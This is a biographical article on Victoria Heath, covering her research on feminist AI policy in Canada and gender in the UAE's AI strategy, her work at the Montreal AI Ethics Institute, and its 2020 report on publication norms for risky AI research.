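# Victoria Heath: career and work at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

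## Education, early career and research on national AI policy

Victoria Heath is a researcher and communications specialist who worked at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute around 2020 and 2021. She has written about women in technology policy, governments' use of automated decisions and, with colleagues at the institute, the rules that AI researchers should follow. Most of the public record about her consists of her publications in a human rights yearbook, an academic book and the press, along with short biographies posted by several employers.

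AI ethics is the study of how artificial intelligence systems affect people and society, and of the rules that should govern how they are made and used. Typical questions include whether software that sorts visa applications treats all applicants equally, and who is responsible when police facial recognition identifies the wrong person. Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2018 as an international non-profit to help the public understand such questions. According to its *About* page, the institute publishes a newsletter, a plain-language dictionary and the State of AI Ethics Reports, and takes part in public consultations on AI policy. It relies on donations and sponsors and puts nothing behind a paywall.

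### Education and early posts

Most of the biographies are undated, so the years of several posts are unknown. The earliest seems to be from the NATO Association of Canada, where Heath was a research analyst and had edited the Women in Security programme. She received a BA with honours in history and political science from Virginia Tech in 2013, concentrating on the Middle East and women's rights. In 2013 and 2014 she served in AmeriCorps, the US national service programme, as a tutor and adviser at a charter school in Newark, New Jersey. The association also lists research on US foreign policy and Congress for Project Vote Smart, which gathers information on American politicians. It lists further research in Kakuma, Kenya, on women's health and refugee issues for the Lutheran World Federation, a church body with aid programmes.

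Heath was then studying for a Master of Global Affairs at the University of Toronto's Munk School and expected to graduate in 2016. Later biographies confirm that she earned the degree. As a student, she started a Migration and Policy Coalition at the university and co-chaired her programme's 2016 crisis simulation.

Heath next worked in communications. She was content coordinator for the entrepreneurship programmes at MaRS Discovery District, a Toronto centre that supports new companies, according to MaRS's *Victoria Heath* page. She was later digital communications officer at the Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre in the University of Toronto's business school. She left the institute for Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences. Creative Commons (2019) announced on 5 September 2019 that she had just started as its communications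 manager. Her writing there included posts on open access to research during the Covid-19 pandemic and a series for Women's History Month. Creative Commons' *Victoria Heath* profile also lists her as a volunteer researcher at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, so she began her AI ethics work there while employed elsewhere.

At MaRS, Heath listed her interests as media, business and security in the Middle East, chiefly the Gulf. By the time of her GISWatch profile, which dates from her time at Creative Commons, they were technology, gender and security, still mainly in the Gulf. She attributes the regional focus to a childhood in Saudi Arabia. Her research on the Gulf ranged from the campaigns for women's right to drive to the place of gender in the national AI strategy of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

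### Canada's AI programme and its feminist commitments

Before the UAE study appeared, Heath had raised a similar question about Canada. In May 2019 the Canadian government created an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence of researchers, academics and business executives. Later that month Heath co-wrote a *Toronto Star* article with Irene Poetranto of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies technology and human rights, and Petra Molnar of the university's law faculty. They criticised the council's lack of diversity and, according to a summary by the Institute for Gender and the Economy, wrote about the importance of civil society in deploying and regulating AI.

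The three developed the argument in the Canada chapter of *Global Information Society Watch 2019*, a yearbook on AI and human rights that the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) produced with the free-expression group Article 19 and the Swedish aid agency Sida. Its 40 country reports concentrate on the Global South, a loose name for low- and middle-income countries. Canada is therefore an unusual case in the volume, as a rich state with money for AI and declared principles against which to judge it.

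The chapter's title, *Feminist or not?* (GISWatch, 2019), comes from those principles. Justin Trudeau's government called itself feminist in 2015, and followed this with a feminist foreign aid policy and CAD 160 million for women's and indigenous organisations. In 2017 it published the world's first national AI strategy, a plan for developing, using and regulating the technology, with CAD 125 million in funding. Heath, Molnar and Poetranto ask whether the state's use of AI in immigration and policing is compatible with its commitments to human rights and gender equality.

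The paper begins with the people who build AI systems. Women held 25% of Canadian technology jobs and about 28% of scientific occupations, while men held more than 80% of AI professorships. Women with at least a bachelor's degree in the Canadian technology industry earned nearly CAD 20,000 a year less than comparable men, and the gap was wider for visible minorities. The paper draws on the sociologist Judy Wajcman to argue that technology reproduces the social relations in which people make it. Its example is voice assistants with helpful, submissive female personas, such as Apple's Siri.

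In their view, better hiring would not be enough, because the data may also be biased. They cite research in which facial recognition software that used mug shots inferred a false relationship between skin colour and imprisonment, and other work showing that such software fails more often on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women. This matters for the rest of the chapter because, if a diverse team can still produce a biased system, someone has to check the system itself.

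Canada was already using several such technologies. Its immigration authorities had experimented with automated decisions since 2014, and in 2018 they began two pilots in which algorithms picked out routine visitor visa applications from China and India for faster processing. The border agency used facial recognition at passport control in place of an officer's first screening. Toronto police compared pictures of suspects with about 1.5 million mug shots. Canada had also tested a lie detector that reads eye movements, voice, posture and facial gestures, similar to iBorderCtrl, a system piloted at borders in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The authors ask how such a machine would account for the effect of trauma on a refugee's memory, or for differences in how people communicate by culture, age and gender. They also ask how a person could challenge the result.

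They draw on Molnar's earlier work for the legal risk. *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018) found that automated decision-making in Canada's immigration and refugee system threatened to violate domestic and international human rights law.

The evidence of harm to women in particular is thinner. The chapter says that women and children may face greater danger if a repressive government obtains their data. It cites more than 30 interviews in which survivors of domestic abuse told *The New York Times* how abusers had used "smart home" devices to watch or frighten them, and it notes that some immigrant women in Canada had sought asylum because of gender-based violence. But the interviews concerned private devices, and the chapter has no refusal or error rates for women and men from the Canadian visa pilots. It therefore gives good reason to examine the pilots but doesn't show that they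 put women at a disadvantage. It also criticizes the pilots' lack of transparency, which left outsiders few ways to find out whether they did.

Their seven recommendations are mostly about oversight. They want a more representative Advisory Council, a code of ethics for deploying AI, and transparency about government systems, with a law similar to the European Union's rule on automated decisions about individuals. They ask officials to work with refugees and asylum claimants, fund education about AI, and check that government experiments comply with human rights law. They also want the government to evaluate AI tools with gender-based analysis plus (GBA+), its own method for assessing how a policy affects different groups of women, men and non-binary people.

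The complaint about advisory bodies came up again in 2025, when the government set up an AI Strategy Task Force. Critics called it "industry-dominated", although it had members from a public-sector union and the First Nations Technology Council. Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reported a campaign for a separate body to represent civil society. According to ISED, the federal industry department, the task force has since finished its work, and Canada's new national strategy dates from June 2026. APC is more favourable on gender-based analysis, and its later research on AI and gender-based violence names Canada among the countries with promising models.

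### Women in the UAE's AI strategy

GBA+ is a Canadian form of gender mainstreaming, which Heath made the main proposal of her study of the UAE. She wrote the study alone, as a 43-page chapter in the Springer volume *Artificial Intelligence in the Gulf*. Springer sells the chapter, and the public abstract gives the questions, method and conclusions but not the evidence.

In *Women and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Heath (2021) asked whether women's participation in developing, deploying and governing AI is vital to the future success, security and prominence of nations and, if so, whether national AI strategies should make women's inclusion an exclusive priority, meaning an aim in its own right. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a common name for the present wave of digital technologies, including AI.

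For her qualitative research, she read academic work from security studies, business, science, technology and gender studies, along with news articles and data from governments and intergovernmental organisations. She warned that adequate data and theory did not yet exist, and that there was little academic research on national AI strategies beyond questions of national security.

At the time, 27 countries and the European Union had coordinated national AI strategies, but Heath found that none made women's inclusion, or gender more broadly, an exclusive priority. She concluded that including women is a significant factor in the successful development, deployment and governance of AI. To achieve this, she suggested gender mainstreaming, which UNESCO defines as deliberately considering gender "in all stages of program and policy planning, implementation and evaluation".

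Heath's second question concerns making women's inclusion an exclusive priority, while the abstract recommends mainstreaming, though a strategy could use both. A government that makes inclusion a separate priority can give it a target, a budget and a responsible official, but can then ignore women in the rest of the plan. Mainstreaming requires every official to consider gender under every heading, which covers more of the plan but makes it easier for each official to leave the work to someone else.

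The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* sets eight objectives for making the country a world leader in AI by 2031, with up to AED 335 billion in extra growth. The English text does not mention women or gender. This gap is plainest in the objective on talent, where the government gives no separate figures for women and men. The government proposes to give extra training to a third of science and engineering graduates, about 2,000 students a year, and to train all senior officials. It classes 60% of the workforce as having low digital skills and estimates that automation may affect almost 300,000 jobs in administration and government, including about 125,000 held by UAE nationals.

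Under mainstreaming, planners pursuing that objective would find out how many of the threatened jobs women hold before designing the retraining. They would record who took the training places and later compare how many women and men had moved into AI work.

### How well the two claims hold up

Heath answers her first question with a causal claim about countries, which a qualitative review can only partly support. Such a review can provide reasons to believe the claim, such as that a country that recruits from its whole population has more talent to choose from, and that a more varied group of designers may notice failures that others miss. It cannot show how much of a country's success comes from including women, because countries that include more women also differ in wealth, universities and much else. To estimate that, a researcher would need an agreed measure of success, comparable figures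 on women's participation over many years, and a way to separate the effect of their participation from other factors.

If "vital" means that a nation cannot get ahead without high participation by women, newer figures make the claim look wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts more AI talent in the United States than in any other country and describes the field's gender gaps as deeply entrenched. The highest shares of women among AI inventors and authors are elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads in AI security, privacy, cryptography and women's empowerment*: 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, 30.1% in Australia and 29.6% in Canada. A country can evidently lead in AI talent without having the highest share of women in the field. The milder wording of Heath's conclusion, "a significant factor", could still be right, since the United States might do even better with more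 women in the field, but a few national percentages cannot settle that.

The case for including women does not rest only on national success. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* reported that UNESCO researchers gave language models the openings of sentences about people of a stated gender, and about 20% of the completions showed sexist or misogynistic attitudes. Women have an interest in how governments deal with such systems, whatever their country's ranking. Hiring more women would not by itself remove the bias. Jayathma Wickramanayake of UN Women told UN News (2026) that models take their bias from decades of human writing, and Heath and her co-authors had made much the same point about data in the Canada chapter.

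The finding about national strategies is easier to check, though the later counts use a looser test than Heath's because they record only whether a government addresses gender at all. According to UN Women's *Innovation and Technology* page, 24 of 138 countries referred to gender in a national AI strategy, and 18 had substantive provisions. The first Global Index on Responsible AI, a comparison of government policies, also covered 138 countries, with data from November 2021 to November 2023, according to Open Data Kosovo's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). In that edition, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found 24 countries with frameworks on gender and AI. UN Women may have taken its figure from the index, in which case it describes the position in 2023, although news outlets were still repeating UN Women's numbers in June 2026.

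By September 2025 the number had more than doubled. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, its summary of the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance counted 55 countries out of 135 with gender-related frameworks and found evidence that 24 of them were putting theirs into practice. Frameworks include laws and guidelines as well as strategies, so some of the 55 may not have a strategy with a chapter on women. Still, governments now mention gender much more often than they did when Heath was writing. International advice has also moved towards her proposal. In November 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends ways to build gender equality into AI policy.

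The UAE has changed less on this point. The OECD's *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025) entry, which an analyst updated in December 2025, still lists the 2031 plan as the national strategy. The country's ambitions have since grown. The Dubai Media Office reported that in May 2026 the cabinet approved the first services for a plan to move half of government services and operations to agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

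Emirati officials pursue gender balance mainly through policies separate from the national AI strategy. The UAE Government's *UAE Gender Balance Council Strategy 2026* aims to narrow the gender gap in all sectors and reach balance in decision-making posts, and a successor for 2027 to 2031 is in preparation, according to the Dubai Media Office. Officials came closest to Heath's subject in October 2023, when they met experts in Dubai to discuss a framework for gender balance in the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The Dubai Media Office described the framework as the world's first. Gender mainstreaming in UNESCO's sense would still require the officials who plan AI training and services to consider gender in their own programmes, and the national AI strategy includes no such instruction.

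## Positions and daily work at the institute, and the later career

Heath started at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute as a volunteer while working for Creative Commons, and by March 2021 she was its Associate Director of Governance and Strategy. The State of AI Ethics Reports name the people behind each issue, so her positions can be dated to within a few months.

### Titles and dates

Heath was a researcher on the 15-person team that produced the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), and she had the same title in *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021). She became associate director between January and 24 March 2021, when she moderated a panel whose transcript, *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook, explained* (2021), is the first dated record of her promotion. She may have kept her job at Creative Commons into 2021, because one of her posts there,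 on its 2020 annual report, refers to 2020 as "last year".

Heath was still associate director in April 2021, when the institute published *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021). In Volume 5, published that July, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) thanked her as a contributor, separately from its own team. It thanked Alexandrine Royer, Muriam Fancy and Shannon Egan, who had all been on the April team with her, in the same line. The four had probably left the staff by that summer. Heath was not among the 19 contributors the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) thanked in Volume 6, published in February 2022.

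Heath's communications post was at Creative Commons. At the institute, Mo Akif was director of communications in both the October 2020 and April 2021 team lists, and Heath has no communications title in any of the lists that include her. Her work at the institute did draw on the same skills, since much of it consisted of explaining academic papers to people who would not read them.

Her main co-author at the institute was Abhishek Gupta, who directed it. They wrote two works together in 2020. Gupta was also a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, where he sat on an internal board for responsible AI. Microsoft was one of the large technology companies whose conduct the institute's reports examined.

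### How the institute made its reports

For each State of AI Ethics Report, the staff chose research papers and news articles from the preceding months and sorted them by subject, such as privacy, labour or disinformation. They summarised each paper in a few pages under the heading "Go Deep" and each article in a few paragraphs under "Go Wide". Outside experts introduced many of the chapters. The institute released the reports under a Creative Commons licence.

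The research summaries of October 2020 have no bylines, so Heath's share of that issue is unknown. From January 2021 the institute named the writer of each summary, and Heath signed two in the January issue and two in April. Gupta signed many more and wrote all the article summaries. Staff added their own insights to the original material, as the institute warned readers, so it is sometimes hard to tell a paper's argument from the summariser's opinion.

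BCG Gamma, part of the Boston Consulting Group, and Borealis AI, the research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, sponsored the January 2021 issue. Gupta wrote that their support helped keep the reports open to everyone and pay contributors fairly. A managing director of the Boston Consulting Group wrote the foreword, and Kathryn Hume, the interim head of Borealis AI, introduced the chapter on discrimination, which contains Heath's first signed summary. Hume wrote that the paper Heath summarized gave ample evidence of how stories about AI celebrate a kind of intelligence prized by the white North American men who had led the field.

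### Heath's research summaries

That paper was *The Whiteness of AI*, by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge. They observe that humanoid robots, voice assistants and the AI shown in stock images and films usually look or sound white. A machine can seem white because of its name, voice or dialect as well as its colour. In one experiment they cite, participants commented on videos of a female android that appeared Black, white or East Asian. They were most negative about the Black robot, and the Black and Asian robots each received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one.

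Cave and Dihal argue that people imagine intelligent machines as white because Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with white people. They consider it insufficient to say that white designers make white machines without thinking about it, because white is not the default for every invented being; science fiction often portrays extraterrestrials as East Asian. They also suggest that machine servants allow white people to imagine a life of leisure with no people of colour in it, even as servants. One harm they expect is that public debate about automation will focus mainly on the jobs of white professionals.

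The android experiment is better evidence than the comparison with extraterrestrials, because a designer could treat white as the default for anything human-like and make aliens look foreign without connecting whiteness with intelligence. Heath does not raise this or any other objection. Her summary follows the paper closely and sympathetically. Its most noticeable addition is a suggestion that readers type "robot" into Google Images to see the pattern.

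Her second summary in the January issue covers a paper on AI ethics in South Korea, China and Japan by Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations. Gal had written the foreword to the previous report, in October, praising the series for cutting through hype and for being free to read, but adding that, like most AI ethics initiatives, the reports were "mostly Western-focused and facing".

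Gal places each country on a range between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as a partner. South Korea is towards the tool end because its official guidelines put humans clearly above machines. Gal also finds a conflict between two South Korean codes from 2018. Under the government's guidelines, developers should eliminate bias. Under the code from KAIST, a technical university that had faced protests over its role in developing autonomous weapons, AI should follow human intentions and, if several people are involved, obey the one with the highest priority or closest relationship. A system that always obeys the person of highest rank could reinforce the discrimination that developers are supposed to remove.

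Chinese officials and companies also treat AI mainly as a tool, though some Chinese academics have proposed that machines should have privacy and that people should not be biased against them. Japan comes closest to treating AI as a partner. Some owners there have held religious rites for Sony's robot dog, Aibo, when it broke down, and one company makes a holographic "virtual wife" that is also a home assistant.

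Gal describes three ethical problems. Designers often model these machines on young women, as Microsoft did with Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot with more than 660 million users. They also give tools the traits of a desirable partner, which Gal calls the "Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox". People who grow used to social robots may come to value human relationships less, a danger that South Korean officials call "antisocial" development.

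The range helps compare the three countries, but a country's place on it depends on the evidence used. South Korean officials describe AI as a tool, while South Korean television dramas cast robots as relatives, friends and lovers. Heath notes that all three countries are changing position. She also compares online advertising with Japan's plan for systems that anticipate people's needs, and expects the three problems to cause growing tension everywhere.

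In April 2021 Heath again chose, or received, a paper about people outside the usual debate. Chinmayi Arun's *AI and the Global South* uses the term for oppressed people anywhere, including refugees in Europe, and separates them from the rich elites of countries such as India and China. Arun describes four cases of harm:

- Facebook, a company from the North, played a part in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.
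- In India, a software billionaire helped to create Aadhaar, a mandatory biometric identity system that has shut some people out of welfare.
- Governments and aid agencies in Europe collect refugees' biometric data and put them under surveillance.
- China sells surveillance technology to authoritarian governments in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

These cases matter to Arun's argument because a rule aimed only at Western companies would not cover three of them. Arun proposes human rights law as a common standard, and one suggestion is to require governments and companies to assess the effects on human rights and consult the public before introducing a system. The third case is close to Heath's earlier work on automated decisions about immigrants in Canada. In her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she stresses that people in the South have fewer institutions to protect them, and writes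 that work to reverse these harms should already have begun.

Her other summary in that volume covers a psychology experiment by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues on whether a robot can make people take more risks. The researchers had 180 undergraduates, 154 of them women, play a game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon that might burst. Some played alone, some beside a silent robot, and some with a robot that urged them on. The students with the encouraging robot pumped more and burst more balloons than the others, and unlike the others, they did not become more careful after a burst. The silent robot did not affect how students played.

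Heath engages more with this paper than with the others. She suggests repeating the experiment after letting participants get to know the silent robot, and asks whether it would be ethical to use a robot to help someone stop smoking or drinking. She also wonders whether people who struggle to resist their friends' bad influence would find a machine's even harder to resist. However, the encouraged students also earned significantly more money, so the extra risk paid off on average. The study shows that a robot can influence people, but not that its influence harmed them.

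Heath also wrote the introduction to the volume's last chapter with Egan and Fancy. They argue that people think of the digital world as a kind of magic because they do not see the cables, server farms and human labour behind it. Their example of a physical limit is Kyrgyzstan, where mountains make it hard to lay cables and most people have no internet access. A local group built an offline box that holds 500 books, 250 videos and four million Wikipedia articles. The three ask that any AI policy take account of developers' power over users and respect basic human rights.

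### The panel on Timnit Gebru's dismissal

The January 2021 report opened with an essay, *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook*, by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Moya Bailey introduced the term "misogynoir" in 2010 for the combined racism and sexism that Black women face. The essay was a response to events at Google, where Timnit Gebru had co-led the Ethical AI team until December 2020. Gebru had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental costs and possible misuse. According to the essay, Google approved the paper internally and then told the authors to retract it. Gebru asked for an explanation, and Google dismissed her, though it described her departure as a resignation.

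Turner, Wood and D'Ignazio argue that this followed an old pattern, in which a Black woman makes a contribution that exposes an injustice and others refuse to believe she could have made it. They then dismiss and discredit her, and may gaslight her by trying to make her doubt her own account. Finally, they erase the contribution from the record and replace it with a revised story. One of the historical examples Turner, Wood and D'Ignazio give is Phillis Wheatley, an 18th-century poet whose contemporaries doubted that a Black woman could write such poetry.

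Heath moderated the institute's panel on the essay, where the three authors and Gupta spoke. She first asked for a definition of misogynoir and had the authors explain the pattern step by step. She then asked what Gebru's dismissal had exposed in AI ethics, why the authors had chosen their historical examples, and whether the present moment felt different from earlier ones. Gupta answered the question about Gebru's dismissal by pointing to the gap between what an organisation claims to care about and what it does.

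Her later questions were more practical. She asked D'Ignazio how to involve everyone in this work instead of leaving it to the people who suffer the harm. D'Ignazio replied by inviting white people to make racial justice central to their own work. Heath also asked how people could be allies when speaking up might put them at risk. Wood told listeners not to feel guilty if they had to protect themselves, while Turner encouraged them to look for situations where they had some influence. Gupta recommended citizen juries, which bring the people a system affects into its design, and cited his employer, Microsoft, as one company starting to use them.

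Heath did little to test the essay's claims. She called Gebru's departure a "firing", as the authors did and Google did not, and she did not ask how to distinguish the pattern they described from an ordinary dispute over a research paper. The panelists were unlikely to ask, since they were the essay's three authors and the founder of the institute that had published it. Her questions worked well for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's purpose, which was to explain the essay.

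### The institute after 2021

Volume 6, at almost 300 pages, was the last State of AI Ethics Report for more than three and a half years. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute stayed active in the meantime. It lists press articles from 2022 and 2023, including one on "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without employer approval. It also lists the consortium of the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute at NIST, the American standards agency, as a partner.

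Gupta has since died. Purdue University's partner page, *The Montreal AI Ethics Institute*, refers to him as "the late Abhishek Gupta" but gives no date. Renjie Butalid, the other founder, has continued as director. His *Beyond Consultation* (2025) is about making AI governance in Canada more inclusive, a subject close to the complaint Heath and her co-authors made about the country's advisory council in 2019.

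Butalid edited the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7* with Ismael Kherroubi Garcia and Connor Wright, who had been a researcher on the October 2020 team with Heath. The report came out in November 2025, and its contributors included some from outside AI research, such as Anna Sikorski of ACTRA Montreal, the Quebec branch of a Canadian performers' union. The institute then called for contributors to Volume 8, which its website lists with the date November 2026.

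### Heath's later career

Heath often held several posts at once. According to GISWatch, while at Creative Commons she was also a global adviser to the Womenpreneur Initiative and a senior research fellow at the NATO Association of Canada. Her biography in Volume 4 also lists the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Access Now, a digital rights group, among the organisations she had worked with. It includes a second job she held in April 2021, as programme manager of Moon Dialogs for the Open Lunar Foundation.

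Open Lunar's *Moon Dialogs* describes the programme as a forum on policies, norms and laws for activity on the Moon, with Arizona State University and part of the MIT Media Lab among the contributors. The subject was new for Heath, but like her work on AI, the forum relied on voluntary frameworks that organisations could adopt without waiting for a law. No reliable source connects her with a later post, and her name is common enough that a single match would be weak evidence.

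## The 2020 report on publishing risky AI research

AI researchers usually publish openly, which lets other people check their claims and build on their methods. Openness can also help people who want to do harm, since a system that restores a patient's lost voice may let a fraudster imitate a stranger's. Publication norms are the shared rules and habits that govern what researchers publish, when, in how much detail and after what review. Biologists and computer security specialists already had such rules for dangerous findings, but AI researchers had hardly begun to write theirs when Heath and her colleagues took up the subject in 2020.

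The best-known dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, noted that some people supported the decision, while the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that it was either futile or a way to create hype. They found the same conflict within the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. One principle calls for restricting access when misuse is very likely to endanger public health or safety, while another states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all".

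### How the report came about

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute held two public workshops on publishing risky AI research, on 13 and 20 May 2020, with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit alliance of technology companies, universities and civil society groups. It published the results that September as the *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI*. The staff call the document a "submission" on its web page and say its goal is to give publishers clear recommendations. The named contacts are Abhishek Gupta, Camylle Lanteigne and Heath, who was then a researcher. No section has a byline, and the text does not separate the staff's ideas from those of workshop participants, so Heath's own contribution is unknown and the views are best read as joint.

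The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) starts from eugenics and the atomic bombing of Japan, and argues that research is inseparable from its effects. It objects that a small, privileged group takes risks on behalf of millions of people, and that journals judge papers purely on scientific merit.

One of the report's examples is a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. According to the report, other researchers pressed Springer, an academic publisher, to withdraw it. According to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), however, a university press release had announced that the paper would appear, but Springer later stated that it had only been considering the paper for a conference and had rejected it. If Springer did reject it, the case is weak evidence that such papers get through peer review.

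### The six recommendations

Two of the recommendations are meant to take effect before a project starts. Researchers would publish the results they expect, including the social and ethical effects. Many psychologists now publish their hypotheses and methods before an experiment, to stop people from manipulating data to get statistically significant results. In AI, the practice is also meant to make researchers think about harm while they can still change course. The report suggests drawing up a list of journalists interested in how a project benefits society, although that would reward researchers for predicting benefits but not harms.

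The report also calls for every conference and journal to require a broader impact statement, in which researchers describe the possible good and bad effects of their work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had just introduced this requirement. The report warns that the statement could become another "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if people write it only to avoid rejection. For the statement to be useful, researchers have to think about these effects from the start of a project, and the report asks senior researchers to teach newcomers to do this.

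The institute proposes giving researchers extra pages for negative results, which are insignificant or disprove the hypothesis. Publishers could also require researchers to report all the failed attempts that led to a success, and index those attempts so that others know what has already been tried. This would make the science more reliable, but it has little to do with preventing misuse, and a record of failed attempts would also save time for people with bad intentions.

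The remaining proposals concern who judges a paper. One is a network of peers who would assess the risks and benefits of AI models using the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked people to choose the principles of a new society without knowing their sex, race or class in it, so that they would have reason to choose principles fair to everyone. A reviewer would consider a model from several social positions, perhaps using realistic fictional characters. The authors add that imagining other people's lives should not replace a more diverse group of reviewers.

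They would also make peer review stricter as the risk rises. Their model is the World Health Organization's category of "dual use research of concern", which covers life science meant for good that others could easily misapply. Each risk on a standard list would have a weight for how bad its consequences could be. A reviewer would score the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiply each score by its weight and add up the products:

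total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

The publisher would then average the reviewers' totals. If the average exceeded a preset threshold, the publisher could reject the paper at once, send it to outside experts or publish it under much stricter requirements. Papers below the threshold would avoid the extra work. The authors accept that this could let a dangerous model through as low-risk, but they think there are too many papers to examine every one closely.

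Finally, publishers would get decision-making tools, such as benchmarks and third-party expert panels, and would keep a record of the papers they rejected as too risky. The record would include each paper's subfield and its authors' institutions, and perhaps demographic data, to help reveal discrimination. The report later proposes a public list with the reasons for each rejection. Researchers who suspected discrimination could appeal to a second screening committee, and a third party could have the power to reopen the decision and impose discipline.

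### An imagined paper in the process

The numbers in this example are invented. A university team plans a model that can copy a person's voice from ten seconds of speech. Before starting, the team publishes its expected results and notes that the model could help people who have lost their voices, but could also help criminals. A year later, it submits a paper with an impact statement and its failed experiments. Three reviewers find two relevant risks on the conference's list: fraud (weight 3) and fake political recordings (weight 2). The threshold is 12.

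| Reviewer | Fraud (score × 3) | Fake recordings (score × 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 16 |
| B | 5 × 3 = 15 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 21 |
| C | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 8 |

The average is 15, so the conference sends the paper to an expert panel. The panel might allow the team to publish its method but not the trained model. If the panel advises rejection and the conference agrees, the paper goes on the public list with the reasons, and the team can appeal if it suspects discrimination.

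Suppose, however, that Reviewer B does not think of fraud. B's total falls to 6 and the average to 10, and the paper is published without further review. An overlooked risk counts the same as an absent one, so the reviewers who know least about misuse lower the score. Because the formula adds the products, several minor risks can also outscore a grave one. Six minor risks with a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 3 total 18, while one grave risk with a weight of 5 and the same likelihood scores 15. The formula has no term for benefits, although the authors want reviewers to consider them. The authors also do not settle who would choose the weights and the threshold.

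The team could also have put the paper and code online the day it submitted them. The conference would then be deciding only whether to approve work that was already public.

### Who can judge the risk

The Partnership on AI would instead have ordinary reviewers judge only whether authors had engaged seriously with the consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate multidisciplinary group would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish in full. This better fits what machine learning reviewers know, but it needs more people, and the Partnership concedes that AI peer review is already overburdened. Even specialists can change their minds, as the US advisory board on biosecurity did when it recommended removing parts of some research and then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript.

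If a publisher rejects papers because of the risks described in their impact statements, honest authors do worse than those who keep quiet. The Partnership therefore warns against judging a paper solely by the risks it lists. The institute's scheme gives some protection because reviewers produce the scores, but they would still see the authors' statement. A detailed account of possible misuse could also serve as a "roadmap" for criminals, so the Partnership suggests that publishers might remove parts of it after review.

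What happened at NeurIPS suggests that the institute was right to worry about how researchers would use the statements. Some people took "broader impact" to mean benefits to society, as the US National Science Foundation does in its funding criteria. Others wrote only about harms, and some included research ethics and the conduct of the study. For 2021 the organisers introduced a checklist that covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and includes a specific question about "negative societal impacts". Clearer questions reduce the confusion, although a list is also easy to complete without much thought. To avoid generic answers, the Partnership recommends that researchers discuss only what their own paper makes newly possible and cite earlier work for the rest.

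### What restriction costs

Whittlestone and Ovadya present arguments for both openness and caution. Sharing research spreads its benefits and speeds up progress, while restricting it may leave control of AI with a few rich groups and countries. Restriction may also fail to prevent misuse, because if enough people want a technology, somebody else will probably build and release it. Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that a delay can still be worthwhile if it gives people time to build defences, as in computer security.

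Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, makes a similar argument from the history of encryption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) attributes encryption's strength largely to decades of open inquiry, peer review and attempted attacks. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in them.

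The institute's authors use cryptography in the same way. They praise cryptographers for sharing their systems so that as many people as possible can look for flaws, and they warn that secrecy about AI models leaves vulnerabilities undetected. Yet most of their recommendations would make publication harder, and they list seven possible drawbacks. They recast some of these as advantages, arguing that slower publication would give readers time to digest new work and discourage people from resubmitting a rejected paper with a few quick changes. They also worry that strict rules would shut out newcomers from countries where AI research is young, and that journals might split along political lines.

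Another drawback is a possible "black market" in which researchers circulate rejected work without mainstream criticism. The authors think this is unlikely because academics and company researchers need reputable publications to advance their careers. That is reasonable for young academics, but a company that profits from a model doesn't need to publish in a journal.

The report also argues that publication may weaken scrutiny, because readers trust what a respected journal has approved. It cites a study that claimed to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs, which the press spread widely although leading AI researchers thoroughly debunked it. The case supports the report's concern about publicity, but it also supports openness, since those researchers could debunk the study only because it was published.

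The seventh drawback is the most relevant to companies. Someone with a financial interest in a model could hide an embarrassing finding and call the secrecy "responsible". The Partnership on AI agrees that outsiders find it hard to distinguish real caution from the protection of valuable technology. The institute's public list of rejections would help with papers submitted to journals, but it would not include those that companies never submitted.

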